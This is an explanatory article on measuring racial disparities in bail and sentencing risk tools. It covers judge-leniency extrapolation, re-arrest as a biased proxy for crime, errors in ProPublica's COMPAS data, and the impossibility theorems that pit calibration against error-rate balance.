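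Arnold and colleagues used this method to study race in 595,186 New York cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. That gap could reflect differences in risk, so the researchers wanted to compare the release rates of white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They call any remaining gap disparate impact, after the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent.

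The comparison seems to require knowing how each jailed defendant would have behaved, but in fact it requires only the average risk for each race. Write μ for that average. Then:

- release rate among people who would not fail = share released who did not fail ÷ (1 − μ)
- release rate among people who would fail = share released who failed ÷ μ

The extrapolation put μ at 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. Applied to the raw New York figures, the formulas give:

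| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released and did not fail | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released and failed | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Release rate among those who would not fail | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would fail | 59% | 53% |

Black defendants were released less often in both comparisons. After adjusting for court and time and averaging the two gaps, Arnold and colleagues estimate a disparate impact of 4.2 percentage points, or 62 per cent of the adjusted racial gap of 6.8 points. Differences in risk account for the rest. They estimate that 87 per cent of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and that the disparity was smaller among more lenient judges.

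This result doesn't show that the judges meant to discriminate, because a judge who used accurate risk statistics could also produce such a gap if the statistics differed between groups. A gap of zero also wouldn't show that the system was fair, because earlier discrimination in policing or housing could have affected how people behave after release, and the method takes those differences in behaviour as given.

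### How far the line reaches beyond the data

The average release rate in the New York sample was 73 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on the few judges who released far more people than that, and on the shape of the line used to extrapolate beyond them. Arnold and colleagues tried three shapes. The figures above come from a local linear fit, which gives most weight to the judges with the highest release rates. A straight line through all the judges puts average risk at 33.8 per cent for white defendants and 40.0 per cent for Black defendants. A quadratic curve, which allows one bend, gives 31.9 and 39.4 per cent. With either of these, disparate impact rises to 5.4 points, or 79 per cent of the racial gap. The "two-thirds" that the researchers report depends on the choice of curve and is close to the lowest of their three estimates.

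They also tested the method on a quantity they could observe for every defendant, including those in jail: the misconduct a model predicts from the defendant's file. The researchers took the average prediction for the people each judge released, extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent, and compared the result with the true average prediction for all defendants. The local linear method's margin of error included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This supports the choice of curve only for risk that shows up in the file, because the curve for hidden risk could have a different shape.

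The evidence that a disparity exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. If average risk for white defendants is 34.6 per cent, the average for Black defendants would have to be 51.6 per cent for disparate impact to disappear. That gap of 17 points is nearly twice the largest one Arnold and colleagues estimated. They also calculated bounds without extending the line. Disparate impact lies between 2 and 9 points when the bounds use failure rates at a release rate of 80 per cent, and between 4 and 7 points when they use those at 90 per cent. Kolesár and colleagues later analysed the same New York data with their own bounds, which assume only that assignment is random and that judges affect failures solely through release. Their range was moderately wider than the spread of Arnold and colleagues' estimates, but its confidence interval still excluded zero.

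### Judges who differ in skill

Many studies that compare judges assume that any defendant released by a strict judge would also be released by a more lenient one. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. It implies that judges rank defendants by risk in the same order and differ only in how much risk they accept. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) cites an argument by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that monotonicity also implies all judges are equally skilled, and proposes a looser version that lets skill differ between groups of judges. Kolesár and colleagues note that statistical tests often reject monotonicity, and that direct evidence from panels of judges who rule on the same case also contradicts it.

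*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* uses an example from civil liability to show that a more accurate judge can look stricter overall and yet be much less likely to find a careful person liable. Three judges each hear cases against 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. The most accurate judge finds 95 per cent of the negligent people and 5 per cent of the careful people liable, or 59 per cent of everyone. The least accurate finds 55 per cent of the negligent people and 45 per cent of the careful people liable, or 51 per cent of everyone. *Leniency Designs* (2025) discusses a weaker condition, average monotonicity, under which the judges who would decide against a given person need only be stricter on average than those who would not. Even this condition fails for the careful people in the example. Researchers who compared the judges' cases to learn how a finding of liability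 changes later behaviour could be badly misled.

Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation doesn't need monotonicity. A judge who released everyone would have no chance to use her skill, so her record would show the average risk however well or badly she predicted. The difficulty is extrapolating from real judges to this hypothetical one. In the researchers' simple model, a straight line gives the right answer if skill is unrelated to leniency, and a quadratic curve does if skill rises or falls steadily with leniency.

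Extrapolating along the wrong curve can give a seriously wrong answer. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants would fail if released. A skilled strict judge jails 20 people, including eight who would have failed, so 12 of the 80 she releases fail, or 15 per cent. An unskilled lenient judge jails ten people at random, including two who would have failed, so 18 of the 90 he releases fail, or 20 per cent. A straight line through these two rates predicts 25 per cent for a judge who releases everyone, but the true figure is 20 per cent. The lenient judge's record alone is consistent with anything from 18 to 28 per cent, so it can't rule out the wrong figure. If lenient judges were the more skilled ones, the line would give too low a figure.

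With 268 judges, a steady relationship between skill and leniency should show up as a bend in the data. Arnold and colleagues found a slight bend for white defendants and almost none for Black defendants, so an error as large as the one in the example is less likely. An error would also matter less if it affected both races equally than if it affected only one. If lenient judges were especially poor at predicting risk among Black defendants, for instance, the line would overstate Black defendants' risk and the study would understate disparate impact.

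Disagreement between judges is a bigger problem when forecasting the effect of a new policy. Kolesár and colleagues consider a rule that would make the strictest 90 per cent of New York judges release as many people as the most lenient 10 per cent do. The strict judges' results might not become like the lenient judges' results, because the strict judges could fill their quota with people whom no judge had previously released. The data are consistent with anywhere from none to all of those people failing. Kolesár and colleagues narrow this range by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree, which they base on data from São Paulo, where judges rule on the same cases in panels. Their forecast therefore assumes that New York bail judges disagree about as much as the judges on those panels do.

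### Measuring and correcting algorithms

The same extrapolation can measure disparate impact in an algorithm's recommendations. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a model on released New York defendants, using their charges and criminal histories but not their race, and set its cutoff so that it would release 73 per cent of defendants, as the judges did. Besides average risk, they needed to know how many of the defendants the algorithm would release in each racial group would then fail. They counted such failures among the defendants each judge had released and again extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent.

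The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 7.9 points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The judges' gap in the same cases was 4.2 points. A simpler formula, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. So an algorithm that isn't given race can still do worse than judges on this measure, though it may do better on others. Selective labels made little difference here, since using only released defendants would have lowered the main estimate by 1.2 points.

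*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) traces such gaps to the algorithm's inputs. Suppose Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave the same way after release, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly in the past. If a tool adds four percentage points of predicted risk for each conviction, this difference raises Black defendants' scores by an average of two points relative to those white defendants. For any tool that adds up weighted inputs, the whole gap is found by multiplying the average difference in each input by its weight and summing the results.

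Their correction removes the difference from each input before the developer builds the tool. In this example, the developer would subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's count, adjust the other inputs in the same way, and then estimate new weights. Calculating the differences requires knowing how race and each input relate to misconduct among all defendants, including those in jail, so the researchers again extrapolate from lenient judges.

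A conventional model built on the New York data gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (about 8 per cent) higher than it gave white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removed that gap and reduced mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual outcomes, by 12.1 per cent. The researchers attribute the greater accuracy to correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Since nobody can observe the model's errors for those defendants, the accuracy figure also depends on the extrapolation.

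The legality of such a tool is uncertain. A conventional tool may be open to a claim of disparate impact because it gives different average scores to people of different races who would behave the same way. The corrected tool avoids this difference by adjusting inputs according to race, but courts might treat the explicit use of race as unlawful disparate treatment.

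## Re-arrest as a stand-in for crime, and the aims a score leaves out

Even if judges released every defendant, evaluators would not know which defendants later committed crimes. Most studies count someone as a reoffender if the police arrest that person again. Re-arrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the one evaluators want to measure.

### From offence to arrest

A crime usually reaches a defendant's record only if someone reports it and the police identify and arrest a suspect. A prosecutor then decides whether to bring charges, and a court decides whether to convict. Cases drop out at every step. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey of victims which suggests that the police heard about only two in five violent crimes in 2019. In the paper's data from 16 US states, an arrest followed about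 half of the assaults that reached the police and about a quarter of the robberies and rapes. If the same reporting rate applied to assaults, only about one assault in five would lead to an arrest. Arrest records also contain the opposite error, because the police sometimes arrest people who did nothing.

Missing crimes would do less harm if the police missed the same share everywhere. Suppose instead that people released in two towns reoffend equally often, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in one town and a quarter in the other:

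| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commit another crime | 300 | 300 |
| Arrested for it | 150 | 75 |
| Reoffending rate | 30% | 30% |
| Re-arrest rate | 15% | 7.5% |

A tool that gave everyone in the first town a risk of 15 per cent and everyone in the second 7.5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on re-arrest. But it would underestimate crime in both towns and wrongly make people in the first look twice as dangerous as people in the second. A tool that gave everyone 30 per cent would be right about crime, but an evaluator with only arrest data would conclude that it exaggerated the risk, especially in the second town.

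Arrests also distort the inputs, since most tools rely on a defendant's criminal history. Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar and former public defender in New Orleans, recalled that three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, whereas for a white man they were a very bad sign.

Adding data can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also offend less in future, but is still more likely to be caught. In their simulations of this situation, adding the neighbourhood to a model made it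 better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crimes.

Their general result is that a developer who cares about crime should usually leave out a trait that goes with more arrests but less crime among people who are otherwise alike in the data. Arrest records can show whether the trait goes with more arrests, but the developer has to assume that it goes with less crime.

Two people with the same arrest record may have committed very different numbers of crimes, which a common check for racial bias overlooks. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), developers often declare a re-arrest tool objective because it gives the same score to any two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method that estimates unobserved offences to measure how much the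 gap between arrests and crimes biases the scores.

### Arrests for violent crime by race

Researchers who worry about racial bias in arrest data often restrict themselves to violent crime, where the police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether that is good enough. They used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both Black or white. The reports describe the offender even when no arrest followed, so the researchers could calculate how often offenders of each race were arrested:

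| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The rates in the right-hand column are lower for every crime, although the gaps for rape and murder are small and averaged only about two points within states. The rates in that column would be higher if the police were quicker to arrest Black people for violence.

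Much of the gap for assault comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, which helped produce a statewide gap of 20 points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Some agencies may also fail to record incidents that don't end in an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high.

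A tool trained on arrests for assault would therefore tend to underestimate the danger posed by the disproportionately Black residents of places like Memphis. This does not hold for all crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that Black people and other minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which the police actively look for. A tool that predicts re-arrest for any offence combines both kinds of error, and the net effect depends on the mix of crimes and on local policing.

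There is also a reasonable case that arrests for violence are roughly fair on average. The racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes is close to what victims describe in national surveys, which include crimes never reported to the police. This is consistent with the lower arrest rates for Black offenders if more of their crimes are reported, and crimes against Black victims do tend to be reported more often. But a rough national match does not show that arrests are a fair measure in any particular city or for any particular crime.

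Developers also cannot apply a single correction for race. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining association between race and arrest was small for assaults, and its direction changed with the victim's race and the type of area. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed this literature in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* and found that most tests for algorithmic bias treat arrest as an unbiased measure of crime, and that little research has tried to measure how much bias this causes.

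Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that adjusting a tool for fairness may lower its measured accuracy without making it worse at predicting crime, because accuracy is measured against biased re-arrest data. That is possible, but bringing scores for Black and white defendants closer together makes them more accurate about crime only if arrests exaggerate the difference in offending between the groups. For assaults known to the police, the evidence suggests that arrests understate that difference.

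Proxy outcomes such as re-arrest can also bias comparisons between machines and judges. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) rightly notes that an imperfect algorithm may still be better than imperfect people. But an algorithm trained on arrests has an advantage when the evaluation also measures arrests. A judge who tries to predict crime, and correctly discounts a record built up under heavy policing, would score worse for doing so.

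### Reconviction, missed court dates and the length of follow-up

Using reconviction instead of re-arrest removes many weak accusations, but it misses crimes when prosecutors drop the case or cannot prove it. Reconviction also depends on how courts handle the new case. Dobbie and colleagues found that pretrial detention makes defendants more likely to plead guilty. Two people arrested on equally weak evidence may therefore end up with different records because only one waited in jail.

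Some definitions are narrower still. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons. It counts former inmates as reoffenders if they return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. This leaves out crimes punished with a fine. Because trials take time, researchers may also have to wait well beyond five years to learn about crimes committed near the end of the period.

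Failure to appear is easier to record, because the court knows who was absent, but an absence can mean different things. Judges worry about defendants who flee, while the usual measure, as *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out, counts every kind of non-appearance. People also miss court because of work, transport or confusion over the schedule, and these problems are more common among poorer defendants. Someone who attends nine hearings and misses the tenth because a bus didn't come gets the same label as someone who leaves the state. A text message or a lift might be enough to get the first person to court, but a judge can't see that from a score that combines the two.

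The length of follow-up affects how accurate a tool appears for any of these outcomes. If 15 per cent of released defendants are re-arrested within six months and 35 per cent within two years, a tool that predicts 15 per cent is well calibrated at six months but badly underestimates re-arrest at two years. For a bail decision, the relevant period ends when the case does. A study that follows everyone for two years will include arrests made long after many cases had closed, which detention before trial could not have prevented.

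### Errors in ProPublica's COMPAS data

The best-known dataset in this field has several of these problems, plus one caused by a processing mistake. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later arrests through March 2016. Its finding that false positive rates differed by race started a long dispute over fairness, and the data became a standard test for new algorithms.

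To study reoffending within two years, ProPublica needed people it could observe for two years, which meant those screened by 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. Someone screened in November 2014 and arrested again in 2015 stayed in the file, while someone screened on the same day who stayed out of trouble was dropped. The file therefore contained 998 people screened after the cutoff, every one of them a reoffender. Removing them changes some results a great deal and others hardly at all:

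| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Re-arrested within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Re-arrested, among those flagged as higher risk | 61% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The false positive rate can't change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 extra reoffenders had scores similar to the others'. ProPublica's finding about false positives and race therefore still holds. But anyone who used the file to estimate the probability of re-arrest would have got figures about a quarter too high. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, used the same data in its rebuttal and also missed the error. Barenstein doesn't suggest that the company made a similar mistake when it built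 the tool.

Correcting the cutoff doesn't resolve most of Bao and colleagues' objections. The outcome is still re-arrest, the two-year window still extends beyond the end of many cases, and the file still treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity. They also object to how computer scientists use the data. Some papers have treated a high-risk label as the outcome a defendant would want, only because the dataset codes it as "positive". Others count being granted bail as a good result, though many defendants can't afford it and stay in jail. Bao and colleagues advise researchers to stop using the data as a generic benchmark and to use well-designed simulations if they only want to test a method.

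*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these criticisms but uses the data anyway, to compare its results with those of an earlier method. That is defensible for a technical comparison, but the comparison doesn't support a claim that the new method would make a court fairer, since neither method has been tested against a reliable record of who committed crimes.

### Judges who are not trying to minimise the predicted outcome

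Even if the outcome were recorded perfectly, a judge could appear to make mistakes because she has other aims that the evaluation leaves out. These aims are omitted payoffs, and Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting error in the evaluation omitted payoff bias.

Imagine that a judge has room to release only one of two defendants, and that she considers a violent crime ten times as bad as a missed court date:

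| | Chance of missing court | Chance of a violent crime | Expected harm, in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant accused of shoplifting | 30% | 1% | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Defendant accused of assault | 10% | 5% | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |

The judge releases the alleged shoplifter. An algorithm that predicts only failure to appear would release the other defendant instead. An evaluation based on missed court dates would count her decision as an error, even though she may have estimated every risk correctly. She might also release a riskier defendant who has children at home or would lose a job if jailed, because detaining that person would do more harm.

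This defence can be stretched too far, because almost any bad decision can be explained by some unstated aim, and some aims, such as avoiding criticism in the press, are improper for a judge. An evaluator can test the explanation by naming the aim and measuring it. Ludwig and Mullainathan recommend checking an algorithm against several outcomes, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with different types of crime in New York, but note that this is not yet standard practice. Such checks also work only for aims that can be measured in the available data.

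The law can make the task easier by limiting what judges may consider. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, New York law directs judges who assess risk before trial to focus on failure to appear. A New York judge who fears violence and therefore jails someone likely to return to court may have predicted well but applied the wrong legal test. Other places also allow judges to consider public safety, but the list of outcomes is still fairly short. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) describes the legal aim of bail as narrow and measurable: to release most defendants while minimizing pretrial misconduct.

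Sentencing has no such limit, so a judge may consider how serious the crime was, how much the defendant was to blame, whether he shows remorse and what punishment he deserves. For example, a man of 20 who keeps stealing from shops is far more likely to reoffend than a man of 65 who killed his business partner. A judge who sentenced by risk score alone would therefore give the younger man the longer sentence, which few people would do.

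Better data on a defendant's later arrests would not show whether his punishment was deserved, because that depends on what he did before the sentence. Deterrence is partly about preventing future crime by other people who hear about the sentence, and the defendant's own arrests can't measure that.

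## Why common fairness measures conflict

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims came from the same Broward County records, and both were broadly correct. The two sides used different measures of fairness, and a tool usually can't satisfy both when one group reoffends more often than the other.

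In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a defendant counted as flagged with a score of 5 or more out of 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk. The counts give these results over two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
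| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. Northpointe emphasised the last row. The processing mistake that Barenstein found in this file inflates the reoffending percentages but hardly affects the error rates.

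Some critics said that ProPublica had set the cutoff too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge lowered this ratio to 1.7.

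ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing how the test served its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. Chouldechova illustrates the effect of the error rates with a hypothetical court that gives 12 months to everyone COMPAS flags and two months to everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would get sentences about two months longer on average than white defendants, because their false positive rate is 21 points higher and each false positive adds ten months. Among those who would reoffend, Black defendants' sentences would also average about two months longer.

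### Four measures

The argument over COMPAS involved at least four definitions of equal treatment:

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | COMPAS in Broward County |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | The share who reoffend among people flagged | Roughly met |
| Calibration within groups | The share who reoffend among people with the same score, for every score | Roughly met |
| Error-rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | Not met |
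| Equal flagging rates | The share of people flagged | Not met |

Strict calibration also requires the score to be the correct probability of reoffending. COMPAS gives only ranks, so researchers can check only whether Black and white defendants with the same score, such as 7, reoffend at the same rate. Chouldechova found that they roughly did across the range of scores.

A score can be calibrated within groups and still fail predictive parity, which requires the same share of flagged people to reoffend in each group. Suppose a tool gives people a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of reoffending, these figures are accurate for both groups, and the court flags everyone at 60 or above. If nearly all the flagged people in one group have a risk of 60 per cent and nearly all those in the other have a risk of 90 per cent, about 60 per cent of flagged people will reoffend in the first group and about 90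 per cent in the second. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for turning calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions that satisfy predictive parity. With this method, if the scores are off by at most three percentage points, the share of flagged people who reoffend will differ between the groups by at most six points.

Statistical parity requires equal flagging rates across groups, regardless of who reoffends. Chouldechova considers it useful in hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Most of the dispute has been about the other three measures.

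### Why predictive parity unbalances the error rates

Chouldechova proved that the conflict follows from simple counting. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV ("positive predictive value") the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of N people:

- pN people reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
- These people are a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each of them the tool also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend.
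- The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first term differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and a tool with a PPV of 70 per cent and an FNR of 30 per cent in both:

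| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Group A can have a higher false positive rate even if the tool's designers treated both groups the same. Group A has more reoffenders, so a tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each group flags more people in Group A. In both groups, 70 per cent of those flagged reoffend, so Group A also has more false positives. Because it has fewer non-reoffenders, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

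Base rates account for only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, p/(1 − p), was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If PPVs and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offset only part of this effect.

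A court that wanted equal false positive rates in the example would have to give up something else. If it kept the PPV at 70 per cent and lowered Group A's false positive rate to 12.9 per cent, it could flag only 214 people in Group A, of whom 150 would reoffend. It would miss the other 350 reoffenders, and the false negative rate would rise from 30 to 70 per cent. Chouldechova did the same calculation for Broward County and found that the false negative rate for Black defendants would also have to rise to around 70 per cent.

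Alternatively, the court could keep both false negative rates at 30 per cent and let Group B's false positive rate rise to 30 per cent. It would then flag 210 people in Group B who would reoffend and 210 who would not. Both groups would have the same error rates, but flagged people would have a 50 per cent chance of reoffending in Group B and a 70 per cent chance in Group A. Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be best in at least some cases, and notes that a court could do so by using a different cutoff for each group.

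### The same conflict without a cutoff

Northpointe's critics might hope to avoid the problem by giving judges the probabilities and dropping the high-risk label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not help. They consider three conditions on a risk score:

- The score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
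- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The last two are versions of error-rate balance for scores. Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. With equal base rates, a tool could meet all three by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but the scores would be uninformative. With perfect prediction, every reoffender would score 100 per cent and everyone else 0.

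The proof starts from calibration, which means that if ten people each have a risk score of 30 per cent, three of them reoffend. Their scores also add up to three. The same match holds at every score, so the scores in a group must add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. That total is 500 in Group A and 300 in Group B.

Suppose that reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups. Group A's 500 reoffenders then account for 300 of its 500 points, leaving 200 points for its 500 non-reoffenders, an average of 0.4. Group B's 300 reoffenders account for 180 of its 300 points, leaving 120 points for its 700 non-reoffenders, an average of about 0.17. People who will not reoffend get much higher scores on average if they belong to Group A.

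Choosing a number other than 0.6 doesn't solve this. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration requires:

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

This means x = 1 − y for Group A and x = 0.43(1 − y) for Group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many pairs of x and y would satisfy them.

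Calibration conflicts with equal average scores because each group's calibrated scores must average to its base rate, which is 0.5 for Group A and 0.3 for Group B.

The proof applies however the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this includes scores from human decision-makers, so a judge who wrote down a probability for every defendant would face the same conflict. An algorithm's violation of one of these measures therefore doesn't show that it is less fair than the judges it would replace, and an evaluator has to measure the judges' violations as well.

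The theorem still allows some combinations of fairness measures. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), who found the conditions under which a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. This is possible because they require balance only in the final yes-or-no decisions, not in the scores. But Chouldechova's identity still applies to those decisions, so if the base rates differ, the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome will differ between the two groups.

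### Allowing small gaps

Both proofs assume that the measures must be exactly equal, which few courts would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate each differ slightly between groups. They wrote the rates as whole percentages and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity for both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when the measures had to be equal to 199,314 when each could differ by up to ten percentage points. When each could differ by up to five points, many combinations worked as long as the base rates were less than about 20 points apart.

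That is encouraging, but the count includes many combinations that a court would not want. Groups A and B have base rates 20 points apart. If their PPVs can differ by five points around 70 per cent, and their false negative rates by five points around 30 per cent, their false positive rates can be brought no closer than 26 and 15 per cent. This shrinks the gap from 17 points to 11, still more than double the tolerance. If the false negative rates are around 70 per cent instead, the false positive rates can be about 10 and 7 per cent, which puts all three measures within five points. However, the tool then flags few people and misses most of those who reoffend.

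The base rates in Broward County were closer, at 51 and 39 per cent. COMPAS had an overall PPV of 61 per cent and a false negative rate of 37 per cent. At that level of performance, allowing each of those two measures to differ by five points between the groups could reduce the gap in false positive rates from 21 points to about seven. So the identity alone does not justify a gap as large as the one ProPublica found. Whether a real tool could achieve that reduction depends on how well the available facts separate reoffenders from others in each group.

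Bell and colleagues also looked for workable solutions in five real datasets, on school exams, loan defaults, diabetes and census topics. They knew everyone's outcome and searched for a list of people to flag that would meet all three fairness limits. In the Taiwanese loan data, where 21 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men defaulted, they found such lists at every size they tried. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27 per cent for rural students and 9 per cent for urban ones. They also found none for the Ukrainian-language exam when they compared girls and boys, although those rates were closer together, at 4 and 11 per cent. The identity depends on the ratio of p/(1 − p) between the groups, where p is each group's rate, and here that ratio was nearly three.

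These searches show that a fair list exists, but a tool might not be able to find it. Someone who already knows who will default can choose a list with the right mix of errors, while a tool has to choose before anyone defaults. None of the datasets concerned crime. The problem also gets harder with more groups, because base rates usually differ more among Black women, Black men, white women and white men than they do by race or sex alone.

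Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the score predicts nearly perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) turns this into a simple bound. If a score is calibrated, the two groups' average scores must differ, among reoffenders or among non-reoffenders, by at least the difference in base rates times the score's average error in one group. In the example where reoffenders average 0.6, the base rates differ by 0.2 and Group A's scores miss the outcome by 0.4 on average, so the minimum gap is 0.2 × 0.4, or eight percentage points.

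Another option is to limit the gap between groups on only one measure. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising a weighted count of errors while keeping the difference in false negative rates within a small tolerance. This is easier to satisfy because the false positive rates and PPVs can still differ. To set the weights, whoever builds the tool must state how bad a missed reoffender is compared with a false alarm.

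### What equality costs in accuracy

Some of the racial gap in COMPAS scores could have been avoided with almost no loss of accuracy. Many different models can predict reoffending about equally well overall while giving quite different scores to particular people. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, searched such a set for the models with the smallest and largest racial gaps. They used ProPublica's data and considered models based only on age and number of prior offences, whose average prediction error on the training data was no more than 1 per cent worse than that of COMPAS. The table gives the average score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 100:

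| | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Defendants who reoffended | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any of these models on all three measures. Coston and colleagues argue that this matters in US discrimination law, where an organisation can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it needs the practice. That defence is harder to make if an equally accurate alternative has smaller gaps.

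But no model in this set eliminated the gap among reoffenders or the gap among non-reoffenders, so removing them would require less accurate predictions, or at least a different kind of model. The search also did not require the models to be calibrated within each race. Recorded reoffending rates for Black and white defendants differed by 12 points, so a model that gave both groups the same average score would have to overstate risk for white defendants, understate it for Black defendants, or both.

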